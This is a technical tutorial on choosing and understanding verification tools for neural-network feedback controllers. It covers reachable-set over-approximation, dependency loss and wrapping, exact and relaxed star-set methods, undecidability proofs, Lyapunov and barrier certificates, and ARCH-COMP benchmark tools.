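# Choosing a verification tool for a neural-network control system: plant, time model, activation function and controller size

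## What a neural-network control system is and what a verifier computes

A neural-network control system is a physical process together with a neural network that steers it in a feedback loop. The process may be a car, a quadrotor or the heating of a building. Control engineers call it the *plant* and describe it by equations of motion. The network, called the *controller*, reads the plant's state and returns a control input, such as a commanded acceleration. Designers usually obtain the network by reinforcement learning, or by training it to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. These controllers often work well, but Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) point out in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* that the learning algorithms do not guarantee correctness.

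A verification tool, or verifier, tries to provide that guarantee by proving mathematically that every trajectory from a given set of starting states stays safe or reaches its goal. No number of simulations can do this, because even a small box of starting states contains infinitely many points. Verifiers compute much the same thing and go wrong in much the same way, but they differ in the plants they accept, whether they treat time as discrete or continuous, and the activation functions and network sizes they can handle.

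### A car that keeps its distance

*Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) described a car with adaptive cruise control that follows another car. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, still uses the case, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives its current form. The plant has six state variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed as inputs, and returns the commanded acceleration c. The car's acceleration a changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where v is its speed, so over roughly half a second a approaches a value slightly below c because of drag.

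The network takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, an interval called the *control period*. The command stays constant between readings, which engineers call *sample-and-hold*. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write this as a recursion. With control period δ and controller N, the input during period i is u_i = N(x(iδ)), and the plant follows its differential equation x′ = f(x, u_i) from time iδ to time (i+1)δ, when the network reads the new state. Their model can also include steps that convert sensor data before it reaches the network and clip the network's output. A tool that assumes that the controller reacts continuously, or that the plant moves in discrete jumps, analyses a slightly different system.

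A verification problem also needs an *initial set*, which contains the starting states for which the proof must hold, and a *requirement*, which is the statement to prove. Here the lead car starts between positions 90 and 110 at a speed of 32 to 32.2, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 at a speed of 30 to 30.2, both with zero acceleration. The lead car suddenly brakes with a command of −2, and the requirement is that for the next five seconds the gap stays at or above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed. The gap is initially between 79 and 100 and the required distance is about 52, so the margin is at least 26. The verifier must determine whether the gap can fall below the required distance within those five seconds from any of the starting states.

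### ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. Three such functions account for most of the controllers in this field:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))

ReLU is piecewise linear, with slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. Once we know which side of zero each neuron's input is on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula plus a constant, so a ReLU network is a patchwork of such formulas. This makes exact calculation possible in principle. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe methods that compute the exact output set as a collection of polytopes, but they warn that the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the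 number of neurons in the worst case. A network with 100 ReLU neurons, the size of the car's controller, has 2^100 conceivable on/off patterns, though only a tiny share of them can occur.

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth. The slope of the sigmoid σ at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which varies continuously, so no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce the curve exactly. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that the graph of a sigmoid over an interval is never the image of a box under a polynomial map of any degree. A verifier that works with such images must therefore enclose the curve in a larger set and include an error term. Some methods need derivatives, and ReLU has none at its corner. Two of the seven tools that Wang and colleagues compared accept only differentiable activation functions.

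### Reachable sets and the three answers

The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, starting from any state in the initial set. For a system that moves in discrete steps, let Φ be the function that maps each state of the closed loop to the next. Then R(0) is the initial set, and R(k+1) is the set of all Φ(x) with x in R(k). A tool that could compute these sets exactly could answer any question about the system's behavior over a bounded period, but exact computation is not possible in general for nonlinear systems. Wang and colleagues note that whether a system can reach a given state is undecidable even for nonlinear difference equations.

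Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually larger than it. They commonly work one control period at a time. From the current set, the tool bounds the controller's possible outputs, moves the plant forward one period under those inputs, and starts the next period from the resulting set. Xie and Alanwar show by a short induction that the guarantee holds for any number of periods. If the computed set contains the true set at step k, then its image contains the true set's image. The tool encloses that larger image, so the computed set also contains the true set at step k+1.

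A verifier can prove that the system avoids an unsafe set by showing that the over-approximation never overlaps that set, because the over-approximation contains every reachable state. If the two do overlap, the result is inconclusive, since the overlap may contain reachable states or only unreachable ones that the method added. To prove that the system meets a goal, the verifier must show that the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal set at the deadline.

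The verifier can therefore return one of three answers. *Verified* means that the tool has proved the requirement. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used NNV, a toolbox for neural-network verification, to verify the car in an average of 305 seconds, showing that the computed range of gaps never touched the forbidden region. *Falsified* means that the tool has found a trajectory that breaks the requirement. *Unknown* means that the tool has done neither. It carries no information about safety, because both unsafe systems and safe systems with loose enclosures can produce it. In the 2026 competition, CORA, a MATLAB tool for reachability analysis, returned unknown for a spacecraft that has to keep within a speed limit while docking. The simulations looked stable, but the computed set grew too large to prove the requirement.

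In falsification, a violation found by ordinary simulation is strong evidence but not proof, because numerical integration introduces small errors. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA first simulates random runs and, when one violates the requirement, recomputes that run with sets. From a single starting state, the over-approximation is a thin tube. If the whole tube lies outside the permitted region at some moment, the true state is outside too, which proves the violation. A large over-approximation that lies only partly outside does not prove a violation, because the true state may still be inside the permitted region.

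### A loop that shrinks and appears to grow

How loose can an enclosure get? A loop with one state variable and two neurons is enough to show it:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u, with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and x(0) in [−1, 1].

The controller outputs u = −x for every x, because the second ReLU is zero when x is positive and the first is zero when x is negative. The loop is therefore x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), and the state halves at every step. The true reachable sets are [−0.5, 0.5], then [−0.25, 0.25], and so on towards zero.

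*Interval arithmetic* is the oldest way to compute with sets and takes the least computation. It replaces each number with a range and uses the worst case of each operation. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a+c, b+d], the negative of [a, b] is [−b, −a], and ReLU is applied to both endpoints. With x in [−1, 1], both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−1, 0] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The next state then lies in [−1, 1] + 0.5·[−1, 1] = [−1.5, 1.5]. A second step gives [−2.25, 2.25].

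| Step | True reachable set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| 3 | [−0.125, 0.125] | [−3.375, 3.375] |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±57.7 |

Every interval in the right-hand column is a correct over-approximation, but too wide to be useful. If the requirement is to stay within [−2, 2], the system satisfies it by a wide margin, but a tool based on this calculation returns "unknown" at the second step.

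To reach 1.5, the state must be 1 while the input is +1, but the input is +1 only when the state is −1. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as if they could vary independently, so it includes pairs that never occur. This report calls the error *dependency loss*, because the method loses the fact that the control input came from the same state it acts on. A better analysis of the network does not help, because [−1, 1] is already the exact range of its outputs, and the error arises when the tool passes on only that range.

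In this example, a rough formula for u in terms of x gives tighter bounds than the exact range of u. Suppose a tool can establish only that u lies within 0.1 of −x. The next state then lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, which gives [−0.55, 0.55]. With the same error at every later step, the bounds settle towards ±0.1 instead of growing. Many techniques in this field, from star sets to Taylor models, exist to preserve this kind of link between input and state.

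The same problem appears in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023), which studies a continuous-time plant with two state variables that is stable even without control, and a linear controller that makes it converge faster. The goal is to find a box around the origin that no trajectory leaves. If the calculation uses only the controller's output range, it cannot confirm any such box, because it has to allow the input that belongs to the opposite side of the box, and that input pushes the state out. If it uses the controller's formula instead, it can confirm every box whose half-widths have a ratio between 1/2 and 5/2. The paper describes the range-only approach as treating the controller as an adversary. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already warned of "severe overestimation errors" from simply coupling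 a network tool to a plant tool.

### The wrapping effect

A second source of looseness arises even without a controller. For example, a plant with two state variables might start in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and rotate every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. The true reachable set never changes size. After one step it stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. A tool that stores only upright boxes must then rotate this larger box and enclose the result in a still larger one. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide in each direction.

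This is the *wrapping effect*, the error that comes from repeatedly enclosing a rotated or sheared set in a box. Wang and colleagues describe the standard remedy for linear steps, which is to postpone the boxing by first multiplying the matrices of all the steps together, then applying the product to the original box once. In the example, the product of eight turns is the identity, so the result is exact. Taylor models are also affected, because they consist of a polynomial and an error interval, and the intervals wrap.

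The literature does not use the term "wrapping" uniformly. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) applies it to the loose results of feeding controller output ranges into a plant tool, called dependency loss above. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) applies it to intervals that grow exponentially from layer to layer inside a single network. The wider use is partly justified. In the small loop, the true pairs (x, u) form a diagonal line across a square, and interval arithmetic replaces the line with the whole square, which is a kind of wrapping in the plane of state and input. But the two problems have different remedies, so someone reading a tool's output will want to know whether the tool lost the dependency between state and control input or enclosed a rotating set in boxes too often.

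### Verifying the network and verifying the loop

Many tools verify neural networks on their own, checking that every input in one region produces an output in a specified region. Tran and Xiang distinguish this from verifying a control system, where the requirement concerns the states of the plant, which depend on the physics as much as on the network. The competitions are divided the same way, with VNN-COMP for networks in isolation and the ARCH-COMP category for control loops.

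Checking the network's outputs alone may not settle how the loop behaves, as the small loop shows. Flipping the signs in its controller gives u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The output range on [−1, 1] is still [−1, 1], so any requirement about that range gets the same verdict for both networks. But the loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.5x(k), which diverges through the same sets that interval arithmetic gave for the original, harmless controller. A stricter requirement on the network, such as that u always has the opposite sign to x, would rule out this controller but still admit u = −5x, which overshoots and also diverges, since x(k+1) = −1.5x(k). Similarly, a proof that the network commands braking whenever the gap is short does not settle whether the car keeps its distance, because the command may not change until the next reading, up to 0.1 seconds later, and the acceleration then takes about half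 a second to follow.

To verify the closed loop, a tool must still bound the network's output over a set of inputs. It must do this for each of the 50 control periods in the car's five seconds, using a set computed in its earlier steps that includes the extra states those steps added by over-approximation.

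## Describing the system: plant, time, activation, size and requirement

Choosing a tool starts with a written description of the control loop, which determines which tools apply. A small change in the description can change the verification result. It needs the class of plant, the time model, the activation function, the number of layers and neurons, the control period, the initial set, the requirement, and the *horizon* (the length of time the proof must cover). No standard file format holds all of this yet, so an engineer still has to assemble the description by hand. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the 2026 competition shared its plants as plain code, its networks in exchange formats such as ONNX, and its requirements as a text file.

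TORA, one of the competition's benchmarks, shows how much the entries can vary for a single plant. A spring ties a cart to a wall, and a weight on a rotating arm inside the cart has to steady it. With x₁ for the cart's position and x₃ for the arm's angle, the equations are x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), x₃′ = x₄ and x₄′ = u. Two of its three controllers give these descriptions:

| Entry | ReLU controller | Sigmoid controller |
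|---|---|---|
| Plant | 4 state variables, nonlinear | the same |
| Time model | continuous plant, sample-and-hold | the same |
| Activation | ReLU, linear output layer | sigmoid, tanh output layer |
| Layers and neurons | 3 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers of 20 |
| Control input | u = output − 10 | u = 11 × output |
| Control period | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Initial set | x₁ in [0.6, 0.7], x₂ in [−0.7, −0.6], x₃ in [−0.4, −0.3], x₄ in [0.5, 0.6] | x₁ in [−0.77, −0.75], x₂ in [−0.45, −0.43], x₃ in [0.51, 0.54], x₄ in [−0.3, −0.28] |
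| Requirement | all four variables stay in [−2, 2] | reach x₁ in [−0.1, 0.2] and x₂ in [−0.9, −0.6] |
| Horizon | 20 s (20 periods) | 5 s (10 periods) |

Taking the activation from the network file is safer than relying on a description of it. The benchmark text lists sigmoid hidden layers for both of the smaller TORA controllers, but the results for CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, two of the competing tools, label one of them "ReLU/tanh". A tool that needs differentiable activations would accept the sigmoid version and reject the ReLU/tanh version.

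A single nonlinear term makes the whole plant nonlinear. TORA has one sine, and the car from the previous section has a drag term of 0.0001v². Without the drag term, methods for linear plants could be used on the car, but the proof would then be about a car without drag. Simplifying a disturbance can also limit what the proof covers. The competition's unicycle benchmark adds an error of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration, and JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, which covers fewer cases than an error that changes during the run.

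Simplifying the requirement can reverse the answer. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, one of nine ReLU networks advises a pilot each second. The pilot can often choose among three accelerations, and the requirement must hold for every choice. Some tools cannot follow all the choices efficiently, so the organisers let them assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the requirement under the first strategy and falsified it under the second. The original requirement therefore fails for that climb rate, because it covers both strategies.

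A requirement should also specify when it begins to apply. In the single-pendulum benchmark, for example, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second. The quadrotor must climb into a band of altitudes and stay there, with a horizon of five seconds, but the benchmark gives no deadline for entering the band. The form of the requirement also matters. The docking spacecraft has a linear plant, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the target through square roots. No tool has solved this benchmark, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear requirement.

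Dividing the horizon by the control period gives the number of times the tool must pass a set through the network. That number is 20 for TORA's ReLU controller. It is 500 for CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, because the benchmark lasts 10 seconds and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds.

### Which methods accept which systems

In a survey published online in August 2020, Tran and Xiang compared the methods then available. The first six rows below follow that survey and the methods' own papers, and the last four cover the tools that entered the 2026 competition. A dash means the survey's discussion gives no controller size. For the 2026 tools, the table gives the size of the largest controller each tool verified, counting only controllers whose size the benchmark descriptions state.

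| Method or tool | Plant | Time | Activation | Exact or approximate | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra | piecewise linear | discrete | ReLU | exact for the network's output set | up to 2ⁿ cases for a layer of n neurons |
| Star sets (NNV) | linear or nonlinear | discrete or continuous | ReLU, satlin, sigmoid, tanh | exact for linear discrete-time plants with ReLU or satlin, otherwise approximate | 50 to 200 neurons |
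| Satisfiability modulo convex programming | linear | discrete | ReLU | exact | – |
| Sherlock | nonlinear | continuous | ReLU | approximate | – |
| Verisig | nonlinear | continuous | sigmoid, tanh | approximate | – |
| Bernstein polynomials (ReachNN) | nonlinear | continuous | general, also mixed | approximate, with adjustable error | – |
| CORA | linear or nonlinear | continuous | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | approximate | 500 neurons |
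| CROWN-Reach | linear or nonlinear | continuous | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | approximate | 500 neurons |
| immrax | linear or nonlinear | continuous, without sample-and-hold | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | approximate | 128 neurons |
| JuliaReach | linear or nonlinear | continuous | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | approximate | 500 neurons |

Satlin is a ramp that stays at 0 for inputs below 0 and at 1 for inputs above 1, so it is piecewise linear like ReLU. The polyhedra row comes from Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*. Their plant switches between several linear rules, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), each with its own matrices A and B. Only the network's output set is exact in that row, and the paper uses it to estimate the reachable set of the whole loop. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*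 (2018), Xiang and Johnson extended the approach to plants given by differential equations. They divided the network's input set into boxes and bounded the output for each box.

The table can rule methods out, but it does not show which of the remaining ones is best. Tran and Xiang declined to say which methods were most appropriate or scalable. They said that the field had no standard models and requirements for comparing methods, and that nobody yet knew the answer. The competition for control loops had held its first round the year before. It reached its eighth round in 2026, but Sasaki and colleagues still present it as a survey of existing solutions and decline to rank the tools.

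The tools have changed a good deal since 2020, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) trace several of the changes in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Later versions of Verisig adopted Taylor models, which Sherlock had used before, to reduce the error that builds up over many steps. NNV 2.0 improved speed and numerical accuracy and added support for recurrent and other types of network. CORA and JuliaReach began as general packages for dynamical systems, and their developers gradually added support for neural networks. CROWN-Reach is newer and was developed from α,β-CROWN, a neural-network verifier. NNV, Verisig and ReachNN entered earlier rounds of the competition but not the 2026 one. There are therefore no current results for them on the shared benchmarks, though this does not make their methods unsound.

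In 2020 a tanh activation function ruled out three of the first six rows, but it rules out none of the four tools from 2026. Those tools still differ in how they handle time. immrax assumes a controller that reacts continuously rather than once per control period. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach directly supports VerticalCAS, which combines discrete time with several networks, and both teams wrote custom algorithms for it.

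All these controllers are small. Sasaki and colleagues give the competition's upper limits as a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, with at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs. Much larger figures in the literature usually concern networks on their own. For example, the survey that reports 50 to 200 neurons for star sets in a loop also reports 50,000 for AI2, which checks isolated networks. Manganaris and colleagues add that many tools accept only feedforward networks of shallow or moderate depth, while the most capable robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. An engineer with a controller of that kind may find no suitable row in the table.

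### Which questions have exact answers

Most rows are marked "approximate". Better software could improve some of these entries, but others reflect mathematical limits on what any program can compute. Those limits depend on whether the question concerns the network alone, the loop over a fixed number of steps, or the loop over unlimited time.

For a ReLU network alone, a program can always determine exactly whether any input in a given set leads to a forbidden output, provided that linear inequalities describe both the inputs and the forbidden outputs. Once the on/off pattern of the neurons is fixed, the question becomes a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. A program could therefore try every pattern and would eventually finish, but the number of patterns makes this difficult. Katz and colleagues proved the problem *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method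 for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) report in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in that proof, mainly in how it represented real numbers.

The control loop is harder to verify. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every system, whether some starting state in the initial set leads to a target set when the number of steps is unlimited. The problem is *undecidable* even when the plant only takes the controller's output as its next state.

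The proof builds a simple computer, called a *two-counter machine*, inside the loop. The machine runs a program of numbered lines using two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will eventually stop.

The state of the loop consists of three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. For each line ℓ, a few neurons detect whether the program is at that line. With y = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1), the value

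a = ReLU(y − 2·ReLU(y − 1))

is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 when p is any other whole number. If line ℓ says "add one to the first counter", the network adds a to that counter and to p, which changes nothing unless the program is at that line. Similar groups of neurons handle subtraction and jumps. One pass through the network therefore carries out one instruction, and the loop reaches the target "p is the stop line" exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would decide whether programs stop, and no such algorithm exists.

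A longer program makes this network wider, but the network always has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Shrinking the initial set does not make the problem decidable in general, because the initial set here is already a single point. A second construction needs only one hidden layer if the network may have more inputs and outputs. The counters can grow without limit, unlike any physical quantity, but bounding the values does not make the problem decidable in general either. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an older result by Siegelmann and Sontag that establishes undecidability for networks whose activation function never exceeds 1.

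The proof requires that the number of steps be unbounded. If the number is fixed, it is enough to run the program for that many instructions and check the result. For an initial set with infinitely many points, the argument also uses the fact that a ReLU network maps a polyhedron, which is a region described by linear inequalities, to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant has the same property, as linear and piecewise linear plants in discrete time do, then the reachable set after each step is also a finite union of polyhedra. A tool can compute this set, check every polyhedron in it against the unsafe set and stop at the horizon. Without a horizon, the same procedure will find a violation if there is one but may run forever if there is none. Such problems are *semi-decidable*, and Schilling and Zimmermann prove that reachability is semi-decidable for a broader class of plants whose behaviour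 can be represented by certain automata.

A finite procedure can still be too slow to be practical. Xiang and colleagues divide the inputs to a layer of n neurons into those that switch every neuron off, those that switch every neuron on, and 2ⁿ − 2 mixed cases, many of which may be empty. For a linear plant with 100 ReLU neurons in its controller and 50 control periods, the crude upper limit is 2^5000 pieces. A finite horizon also doesn't give exact sets for nonlinear plants, which generally bend polyhedra into other shapes, or for sigmoid and tanh controllers, although Verisig's developers have a decidability result for some sigmoid networks. Tools usually over-approximate in these cases.

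### Proofs that cover all time

Every method in the coverage table proves something about a finite horizon. That is enough for five seconds of hard braking, but not for a pendulum that must stay upright for as long as the power is on. A particular system may still have a short proof for unlimited time, because undecidability only rules out an algorithm that settles every case.

Such a proof is usually a *certificate*, a function of the state that satisfies a condition at every point of a region. The condition concerns a single step or instant, so checking it doesn't require following the system through time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check certificates with α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on a function over a box and splits the box where the bounds are too loose.

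A *Lyapunov function* V certifies that the system settles down. It is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else, rather like a measure of remaining energy. Let g map each state of a discrete-time loop to the next, let B be a box around the resting state, and choose a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1. The verifier has to show that every x in B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

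- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B; or
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

If a starting state is in B and its V is below ρ, the second condition fails, so the first must hold. The next state is then also in B and has a smaller V, so the same argument applies to it. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value, so the state converges to the resting state. The second condition is included because α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, whereas the region where V is below ρ usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues warn that requiring V to decrease over the whole box is likely to fail even when the certificate is valid.

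For the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) from the previous section, V(x) = x² is a certificate. The next value of V is 0.25x², so the condition holds with κ = 0.75, B = [−1, 1] and ρ = 1. This proves convergence from every state strictly between −1 and 1. Dependency loss can still prevent a tool from verifying this. If the tool treats x and u as independent, it bounds the next state by [−1.5, 1.5] and cannot confirm that the state stays in B unless it splits the box into smaller pieces.

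In continuous time, the condition uses the rate of change of V along a trajectory instead of the difference between steps. It leaves out a small region around the resting state, where it is hard to verify. Meeting the condition therefore proves that trajectories enter this region within finite time and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the resting state itself. The tutorial's version also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. For a sampled controller, an engineer could apply the discrete-time condition to the map from one reading to the next, but would need a separate argument for the time between readings.

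A *barrier function* h certifies safety without requiring the system to settle. The safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and throughout that set h must change at a rate of at least −αh(x), for some positive α. This allows h to decrease inside the set but not at the edge, where h = 0, so a trajectory that starts inside never leaves. Some authors, including Manganaris and colleagues, use the opposite sign, so h is negative on the safe side.

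Developers must first find a certificate, often by training a second neural network to serve as V or h. Manganaris and colleagues point out that training checks the condition only at sampled states, so the result may violate it elsewhere. A verifier therefore has to check the states that training did not sample. Manganaris and colleagues also list as an advantage that certificate methods can work without an explicit model of the plant. This is true of training from recorded trajectories, but the checks that Li and colleagues describe contain the plant's equations, so a proof of this kind still needs a model.

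For a certificate, a "falsified" result from α,β-CROWN means that the tool has found a state where the condition fails. The candidate function is then wrong, but the control loop may still be safe, and another function might prove it.

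## Polyhedra and star sets: exact for linear plants, approximate beyond them

For a linear plant in discrete time with a ReLU controller, the reachable set after each step is a finite union of polyhedra. How a tool stores these polyhedra determines how many control periods it can analyze and whether it keeps track of which state produced each control input.

### Pushing polytopes through the controller

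Xiang and colleagues work with *polytopes*, which are bounded polyhedra, and describe each one by linear inequalities Hx ≤ b. A layer of the network receives an input v, forms Wv + θ and applies ReLU to every entry. Take one on/off pattern of the layer's neurons, and let Q be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The inputs that produce this pattern satisfy two conditions:

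- (I − Q)(Wv + θ) ≤ 0, so no neuron marked "off" receives a positive number;
- Q(Wv + θ) ≥ 0, so no neuron marked "on" receives a negative number.

The conditions for a neuron to be on or off are linear inequalities, so each pattern of on and off neurons cuts a smaller polytope out of the input set. On that piece the layer computes y = Q(Wv + θ), a linear map plus a constant, so the image is also a polytope. The layer's output set is the union of these polytopes over all patterns, and each polytope then enters the next layer. The paper's final formula for mixed patterns omits the factor Q, which an earlier line of the same proof includes. If the formula is implemented as printed, neurons that are off will output negative numbers.

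All 2ⁿ patterns of a layer with n neurons can occur, for example when the input set is a box around the origin and each neuron takes a different state variable as its input, so that the signs of the n variables divide the box into 2ⁿ parts. The count is much lower when the controller has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 100 neurons, that is at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 patterns. Later layers can divide these regions further.

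The pieces also multiply over time, because each piece at the end of one control period becomes a separate starting set for the next. If each piece splits in two once per period, there are 2^50 pieces, or about 10^15, after the car's 50 periods. Xiang and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs less computation, which replaces the union after each step with its *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it. Each period then starts from a single polytope, but the hull also contains states between the pieces that the system may never reach.

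This version was tested on a plant with two state variables that alternates between two linear rules, using a controller with four hidden neurons and random weights. The initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the unsafe set is a square of side 2 centred on (4, 4). For the first five steps, the computed sets do not overlap the unsafe set, which proves the system safe for those steps. Over ten steps they do overlap it, so the result is unknown, although none of 400 simulated trajectories enters the unsafe set.

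### Does the polyhedron method keep state and input together?

Xiang and colleagues describe the version without convex hulls as exact. Their formula for the next set is exact, since it collects Ax + Bg(x) for every x in the current set, where g is the network. However, their algorithm computes the network's output set separately, without recording which control input u came from which state x. It can then combine the two sets only by adding every Ax to every Bu, which causes dependency loss.

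In the small loop from the first section, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is no better than interval arithmetic. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), three of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, warn in *NNV* that polyhedra in a control loop may produce very loose reachable sets.

The fix is to store each piece of the output set with the piece of the state set that produced it. On each piece of the state set, the controller is a single formula u = Kx + r, where K is a matrix and r is a constant vector, so the next state is (A + BK)x + Br. Applying this map to the piece gives the exact set of next states.

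Polyhedra are also slow to work with. A linear map is easy to apply to a polytope's corners but hard to apply to its inequalities, and the opposite is true of a cut. A program that does both has to keep converting between the two descriptions, which can differ greatly in size. A box in 20 dimensions, one for each neuron in a layer of the car's controller, has 40 faces but more than a million corners. When Tran and colleagues compared methods on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, they left out the polyhedron method because it ran out of time on most of them.

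### Star sets

A star set describes a polyhedron indirectly. It has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are basis vectors, and a list of inequalities on the coefficients α:

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}

The inequalities restrict the coefficients and not the points themselves, so the two operations that the network needs are both cheap.

- **Affine map.** Applying Wx + b gives (Wc + b) + (WV)α. The centre and the basis change, while C and d stay as they are.
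- **Half-space cut.** Keeping only the points with gᵀx ≤ h means requiring (gᵀV)α ≤ h − gᵀc. This adds one row to C and one entry to d, while the centre and the basis stay as they are.

Neither operation needs the corners of the set. Querying the star takes more work, for example to find how large a state variable can get or whether the star is empty. Each query is a *linear program*, an optimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle quickly.

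Star sets also solve the problem of keeping state and input together. Suppose the current states are x = c + Vα. On a piece where the on/off pattern is fixed, the controller's output is u = c′ + V′α, with the same coefficients α. For a linear plant the next state is then

x(k+1) = Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α.

Each value of α determines a state and the input that the controller gives in that state, so false pairs, such as the state 1 with the input +1 in the small loop, cannot arise. The inequalities on α carry over, including any cuts that the network added, and the result is exact for that piece. According to Tran and colleagues, these shared coefficients are why star sets avoid the looseness of the polyhedron method for linear plants.

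The coefficients also still describe the starting state, since x(0) = c₀ + V₀α for the initial star. If a piece overlaps the unsafe set at step 30, the tool can add the unsafe set's inequalities to Cα ≤ d. The coefficients that satisfy all of these inequalities give the starting states from which that piece enters the unsafe set. Tran and colleagues use this in NNV to compute the complete set of counterexamples when the analysis is exact.

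### The ReLU step, exact and relaxed

NNV passes a star through a layer by applying the affine map and then processing the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it needs the range [l, h] of the input z over the star.

- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on everywhere and nothing changes.
- If h ≤ 0, the neuron is off everywhere, and its row in the centre and the basis becomes zero.
- If l < 0 < h, the neuron is *unstable*, and the star splits in two. One copy receives the extra inequality z ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other receives z ≤ 0, and its row becomes zero.

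Finding the exact range takes two linear programs per neuron. NNV avoids many of them by first estimating the range from the ranges of the coefficients. If this estimate lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and NNV skips its linear programs.

In the small loop the initial star is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, and the two neurons receive α and −α. Of the four sign patterns, two give pieces of any length:

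- For α between 0 and 1, the first neuron is on and the second is off. The controller's output is −α, and the next state is 0.5α, which covers [0, 0.5].
- For α between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and the second is on. The output is again −α, and the next state 0.5α covers [−0.5, 0].

The patterns "both on" and "both off" require α ≥ 0 and α ≤ 0 at once, so they leave at most the point α = 0, which the other two pieces already contain. The union of those two pieces is [−0.5, 0.5], the true reachable set. In the next period each piece lies on one side of zero, so neither splits again. The exact method therefore needs only two pieces, however many steps it computes.

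Most loops are less cooperative, so NNV also has an approximate method that never splits. For an unstable neuron it replaces y = max(0, z) with a new coefficient y that has to satisfy three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

These describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (h, h), the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between l and h. This method, called the *triangle relaxation*, produces only one star from each input star, but adds one coefficient and three inequalities for each unstable neuron.

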